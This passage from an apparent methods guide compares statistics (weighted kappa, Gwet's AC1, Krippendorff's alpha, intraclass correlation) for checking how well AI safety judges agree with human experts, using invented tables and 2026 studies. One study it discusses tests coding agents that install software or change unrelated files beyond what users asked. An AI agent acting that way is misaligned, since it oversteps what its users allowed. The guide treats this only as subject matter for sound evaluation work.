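With linear weights, *d* is the number of levels between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number. Judge X and the experts differ by one level on ten failures and by two levels on one. Chance would produce about 20.4 one-level and 4.6 two-level disagreements. Linear weights therefore give 1 − (10 + 2 × 1)/(20.4 + 2 × 4.6), or 0.59, and quadratic weights give 1 − (10 + 4 × 1)/(20.4 + 4 × 4.6), or 0.64.

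Weighting doesn't always raise the result. Suppose Judge Y rates the same 51 failures and uses each level exactly as often as Judge X.

| Experts' rating | Judge Y: minor | Judge Y: serious | Judge Y: critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Serious | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Critical | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Judge Y also matches the experts on 40 failures, so its unweighted kappa is the same. But in three of its disagreements the ratings are two severity levels apart, which lowers its weighted kappa.

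| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 78% | 78% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Critical failures rated minor | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Comparing weighted and unweighted kappa shows whether the disagreements are mostly small. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety verdicts on 3,000 model outputs in 12 South Asian languages with those of bilingual annotators. Kappa was 0.64 without weights and 0.67 with them, which suggests that many of the disagreements were borderline. To calculate weighted kappa, the team had to put the four labels in order. They chose unsafe, ambiguous, refusal and safe, but acknowledged that the labels don't strictly form a scale. Levels such as minor, serious and critical do have an order, but the developer must still choose the spacing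 between them, as with severity weights. A developer should choose the weights before seeing the ratings and publish the unweighted kappa too.

Linear and quadratic weights also penalise overrating and underrating severity equally. Underrating is usually the worse mistake in a safety suite, and a symmetric measure cannot show which mistake a judge tends to make.

### When severe failures are rare

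Kappa gives counterintuitive values when nearly all cases belong in one category. The table shows three invented comparisons, each of 100 cases rated either severe or not severe.

| | Balanced cases | Skewed cases | Judge never says "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say severe | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the experts say severe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge says severe | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither says severe | 45 | 90 | 95 |
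| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The balanced and skewed comparisons both have ten disagreements, but kappa falls from 0.80 to −0.05. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in 1990 as a paradox of high agreement and low kappa, and many researchers have since concluded that kappa misleads on skewed data. The statistician Kilem Gwet blamed the way kappa estimates chance agreement and proposed a replacement, AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but its chance term is

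(1/(*K* − 1)) Σ *πₖ*(1 − *πₖ*)

where *K* is the number of categories and *πₖ* is the average share of cases that the two raters put in category *k*. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term can't exceed 0.5. In the skewed comparison it is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.89.

Some evaluators of AI judges have followed this advice. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two people checked 200 pairs of answers that were meant to be equivalent. The checkers agreed on 92% of the pairs, and the paper reports an AC1 of 0.918 instead of kappa. Kappa would have been roughly 0.1, because all but one of the agreements were on "equivalent".

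However, there is a good argument for kappa's low value. In the skewed comparison, the judge missed all five failures that the experts rated severe, and the experts disagreed with all five of the judge's severe ratings. The 90 agreements show only that both rated most cases as not severe. The last column shows a more serious problem with AC1. A judge that never rates anything severe scores 0.95, higher than the judge that agreed with the experts on 45 of 50 severe cases. AC1 may suit a check on whether two people apply a rubric consistently to ordinary cases, but kappa better reflects whether a judge recognises severe failures.

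Kappa still doesn't show whether the judge is bad at recognising severe failures or just had too few to recognise. Separate rates for the two categories are more informative. In the skewed comparison, the judge found none of the five severe cases, so its recall on them is at most 45% with 95% confidence. If it had missed the only severe case in a sample, the upper limit would have been 95%, which rules out almost no values of recall.

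Kappa also changes with the proportion of severe cases, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge rates 90% of severe failures and 10% of the others as severe. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the cases are severe, but 0.43 if 5% are. Kappas from two data sets are therefore hard to compare unless severe failures are about equally common in both.

#### Near-zero kappa in real tests

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for actions beyond what the user asked, such as installing software or changing unrelated files. Three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the team compared the majority label with the verdicts of three AI judges.

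| Violation | Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too few or too many files | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Failing to follow the instructions | Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 0.37 |
| Needless changes to the computing environment | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Needless changes to the computing environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | −0.01 |
| Using excessive computing resources | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | −0.01 |

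Do and colleagues attribute most of the negative kappa values to Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox, since these violations are rare in many of the tasks. The paradox explains how kappa can be low when agreement is high, but it doesn't show that the judges are accurate. With 98% agreement there are only four disagreements in 200 runs, so kappa can be negative only if the judge and the annotators never flagged the same run. The same reasoning applies to Gemini 3 Flash's 15 disagreements with the annotators about the computing environment. The labelled sample therefore contains no evidence that this judge can recognise needless changes to the environment, yet the team used it for its main results, which include such changes in up to 53% of an agent's runs.

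*ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) compared three AI judges with each other in a small test of automated red-teaming. Each pair of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, with kappas from −0.11 to −0.05, and Khandelwal attributes most of the agreement to how common failures were. The published counts fit the 30 prompts of the study's pilot better than the 45 it reports, and they imply that no two judges ever passed the same answer. Disagreement by task type was more useful for deciding where a developer should send human reviewers. The judges split on a third of the instruction-following tasks and on none of the reasoning tasks.

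### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who both rate every case. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings, and categories with or without an order. It equals one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled together. With two raters and no order among the categories, it is almost the same as Scott's pi, so it has the same difficulty with rare categories.

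*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows that alpha and raw agreement can differ widely. Six AI judges assessed the same answers in English and in five translations. When judging whether answers to requests for regulated advice were refusals, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching verdicts across languages 99.88% of the time and Command A 99.89%, but their alphas were 0.86 and 0.00 respectively. The difference in alpha depends on the few answers each judge called refusals, and on whether it also called them refusals in the other languages. GPT-4o mini had 100% agreement but no alpha, because alpha divides by expected disagreement, which is zero when a judge gives every answer the same verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend relying on a judge only when both figures are high.

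The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as severity from 1 to 10. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between raters or random error. For two raters, kappa with quadratic weights is usually very close to the intraclass correlation.

The intraclass correlation depends on how varied the cases are. Suppose the raters' errors have a variance of 0.25. If the true severities have a variance of 1, the correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If the developer selects only failures that look critical, the variance of the true severities might drop to 0.1, and the correlation would then be 0.1/0.35, or 0.29, even though the raters' errors are just as large. The correlation also has several versions, and some ignore a constant difference between raters, so a judge that scores everything two points too low can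 still get a 1. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, says that many studies choose the wrong procedure or leave out what readers need to interpret the result. A developer should therefore name the version used and prefer one that counts constant differences as disagreement.

### How many cases to rate

A rough standard error for kappa from *n* cases is

√(*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ)/*n*)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

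For the balanced comparison of 100 cases, this gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100)/0.5, or 0.06. The 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or about 0.68 to 0.92. Narrowing it to ±0.10 would take about 140 cases.

Skewed data require far more cases because 1 − *P*ₑ is small. If each side calls 5% of cases severe and the true kappa is again 0.80, an interval of ±0.10 requires nearly 800 cases, of which about 40 would be severe. With only a handful of severe cases, the formula becomes unreliable, and kappa can jump when a single case changes. In the skewed comparison, kappa would have been 0.11 instead of −0.05 if both sides had called one of the 90 agreed cases severe, and 0.23 if they had called two of them severe.

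A developer can also choose a sample size large enough to show that kappa exceeds some minimum. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), by Sim and Wright, is the usual reference for this, and it also describes how kappa is affected by prevalence, differences in how often raters use each category, and ratings that aren't independent. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* took its sample size of 59 scans from Sim and Wright's table, with 90% power to reject a kappa of 0.50. The required sample size rises when one category is rare. By the formula behind that table, showing that kappa exceeds 0.50 when its true value is 0.80 takes about 90 cases if half are severe and about 420 if 5% are.

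Adding severe failures on purpose takes less work than rating hundreds of minor ones, but kappa must then be calculated with the same sampling weights as severity-weighted recall. The judge's error rate at each severity level doesn't need these weights, because it doesn't depend on how common each level is in the sample.

Related failures reduce the effective sample size here too, so the interval for kappa should come from resampling whole groups of them.

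### Why verbal labels mislead

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and above 0.80 almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, and other researchers draw them elsewhere. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on their scale but only "moderate" on the one Khandelwal uses.

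The label can also depend on the measure. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, clinicians diagnosed personality disorders in pairs. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial" on the same scale. One pair had a higher kappa than another (0.737 versus 0.600) but a lower AC1 (0.820 versus 0.840). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that the labels for kappa should not be applied to AC1.

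More importantly, words like "moderate" don't reflect how the ratings will be used. Judges X and Y both have "moderate" agreement by unweighted kappa, but Judge Y rates half of the critical failures as minor. That might be tolerable if the tool sorts findings that people will read anyway, but it would be dangerous if the tool closes minor findings automatically.

### AI judges of mental-health conversations

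Several of the most detailed comparisons from 2026 concern chatbots that talk to people in mental distress. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 messages from imaginary users with psychosis, based on published clinical cases, and collected answers from four AI models. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they devised seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer validates a delusion. Two people each applied the criteria to all 64 answers, making 448 judgments apiece, then resolved their disagreements.

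The two people's original judgments agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with their final verdicts, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Agreement varied widely by criterion. Gemini matched the final verdicts perfectly on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help. The lowest kappa was 0.34, for the majority vote on whether an answer embellished a delusion.

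Neither rater had clinical training, so these figures measure agreement with carefully briefed lay people. They also cover only whether unsafe features are present, not how severe they are. Each criterion has only 64 answers. Even if yes and no were equally common and the answers were independent, a kappa of 0.34 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.57. The true interval is probably wider, because the answers respond to only 16 messages.

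In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), two domain experts independently read 100 simulated counselling dialogues and decided whether the AI counsellor's behaviour was harmful. An automated judge, GPT-4o mini, rated severity from 1 to 5, and the team counted ratings of 2 or higher as harmful. The judge's agreement was 87% with one expert, 80% with the other and 78% with a reference that counted a dialogue as harmful only if both experts did. Kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.39.

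The paper describes this as strong alignment and stresses that the judge detected at least 91% of the harmful dialogues. Its published rates are detailed enough for readers to reconstruct the counts.

| | Expert A: harmful | Expert A: not harmful | Expert B: harmful | Expert B: not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 | 63 | 14 |
| Judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The judge disagreed with each expert on more than half of the dialogues the expert considered harmless, labelling five of nine harmful for Expert A and 14 of 23 for Expert B. High agreement was easy to reach because most of the dialogues were harmful. The low kappas reflect a real weakness, which matters because the benchmark's reported attack success rate is at least 91% for every tested model. When Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues had a Gemini model judge the counsellors' replies again, it agreed with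 GPT-4o mini on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on the counsellor model.

Reducing five levels to two also removed most of the information about severity. A judge that gave every harmful dialogue a 2 would have done as well in this comparison as one that distinguished slight from severe harm.

### Experts as the benchmark

A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret unless we know how well the experts agree with each other. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.67, so the judge's 0.64 was about as good as another annotator's. If the annotators had reached 0.95, the judge's 0.64 would be disappointing. In the counselling study, the published rates imply that the two experts agreed on between 76% and 80% of the dialogues that both classified, so part of the judge's disagreement with them may come from the task rather than from the judge.

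In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with varying degrees of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. They rated each aspect as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant. Agreement among the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77. Agreement between their consensus and an AI judge using the same form had an alpha of 0.81 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.87).

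The judge's higher agreement with the consensus does not show that it was more reliable than a clinician, because a consensus contains fewer errors than one person's ratings. Suppose three experts and a judge are each right 90% of the time on balanced yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. Any two experts will agree on 82% of cases, a kappa of 0.64. The experts' majority is right 97% of the time, so the judge will agree with it on 88% of cases, a kappa of 0.76, and will appear better than the experts although it is equally accurate. A fair test measures the judge's agreement with individual experts, or measures each expert's agreement with the consensus of the others.

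Bentley and colleagues also counted disagreements in each direction. In 1,350 comparisons with an individual clinician, the judge gave a lower rating 61 times when the clinician rated the potential for harm as high, and it gave a high rating 53 times when the clinician did not. The judge was therefore not much more lenient than the clinicians overall. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together on the test's scoring guide, so clinicians elsewhere may agree less.

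#### When experts disagree on principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found far less agreement in a similar field. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. They rated most of the answers after receiving the same instructions and calibration that a careful developer would provide. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and alpha for one factor was −0.203. Safety teams most need agreement on suicide and self-harm, where it was lowest.

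Similar answers from the four AI models may have lowered the correlations, but they can't explain the whole result, because some psychiatrists consistently rated more harshly than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the user engaged, and the third emphasised the user's culture. An average of their scores would therefore not reflect any one psychiatrist's view.

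The contrast with Bentley and colleagues suggests that the form of the question affects how much experts agree. Their clinicians answered 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, whereas Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated broader qualities. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that specific items would have fixed the disagreement. A detailed form can also produce agreement by settling the disputed question in advance, for example with a rule that a missing crisis number always counts as high harm. A developer can defend such a rule, but should present it as a policy rather than as an expert finding.

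If experts still disagree after discussion, the developer can report how many chose each level. A failure that two of five experts call critical is different from one that all five call serious, even if the average rating is the same. The developer can then count the automated judge's rating as wrong only when few or no experts chose that level.

Low agreement can also arise because the two ratings measure different things. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared how about 29 practitioners ranked 17 categories of security risk with a ranking based on 6,639 reported incidents. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are consistent with anything from slight disagreement to fairly good agreement. Practitioners ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model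 reads) first, but it ranked twelfth in the incident data, perhaps because companies already defend against it. The practitioners were judging importance, while the incident ranking reflects frequency, so the two can differ without either being wrong. A test suite's automated judge and its experts will also disagree if one rates the worst possible outcome and the other rates what actually happened in the run.

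### Choosing the cases and keeping experts blind

The simplest agreement study uses the failures that both the suite and the experts found, since both have already rated them. These failures are easier to rate than average, because failures that everyone notices tend to be blatant, and the severity of a blatant failure is often obvious. In Part A, such a study would leave out nine failures that the suite missed, including two of the six critical ones.

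To include the nine failures, the developer has to give the judge their transcripts and ask for ratings. Suppose Judge X rates all four minor failures correctly, calls two of the three serious ones minor, and calls one critical failure serious and the other minor. The results change as follows.

| | 51 failures found by both | All 60 on the human list |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 78% | 75% |
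| Kappa, unweighted | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Critical failures rated too low | 2 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The experts should also rate the 30 failures that only the suite found, along with some harmless runs so that they can't assume every case is a failure.

Dropping doubtful cases has a similar effect. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues excluded dialogues on which an expert gave a neutral verdict, nine for one expert and ten for the other. Counting these as disagreements would lower the judge's agreement from 87% to 79% with Expert A and from 80% to 72% with Expert B. This is harsh, but doubtful cases come up in the judge's normal use, and a report should at least include the number excluded.

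Experts must also rate each failure before they see the judge's rating, because seeing it first would bias their ratings towards it, as in the review of runs. If the experts adopted Judge X's rating on three of the 11 failures where they would have disagreed, raw agreement would rise from 78% to 84% and kappa from 0.56 to nearly 0.7, even though the judge had not improved.

Lambros and Wilson's reviewer first labelled each incident from its text alone, then saw the votes of three AI models and made a final decision. Only the initial ratings should count towards agreement.

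### What to report

Studies should first present the full table of automated against expert ratings, because it lets readers calculate any measure of agreement and keeps detail that a single measure loses. Beside it, they should report how well experts agree with each other on the same cases, calculated in the same way as agreement between automated and expert ratings. They can then summarise the results with kappa or alpha, giving its uncertainty interval, its weights and the number of severe cases.

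The direction of the disagreements should be reported separately. Of all 60 failures, Judge X rates 11 lower than the experts do and four higher. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the judge is lenient. Direction matters because a consistently lenient judge may be easy to fix by moving its cut-offs, while one that errs in both directions needs better instructions or a better model.

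The most important figures for safety are how often and by how much the judge underrates critical failures. Judge X underrates four of six (exact 95% interval 22% to 96%) and calls two of those four minor. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge underrates fewer than 10% of critical failures requires at least 29 such failures, even if the judge underrates none of them.
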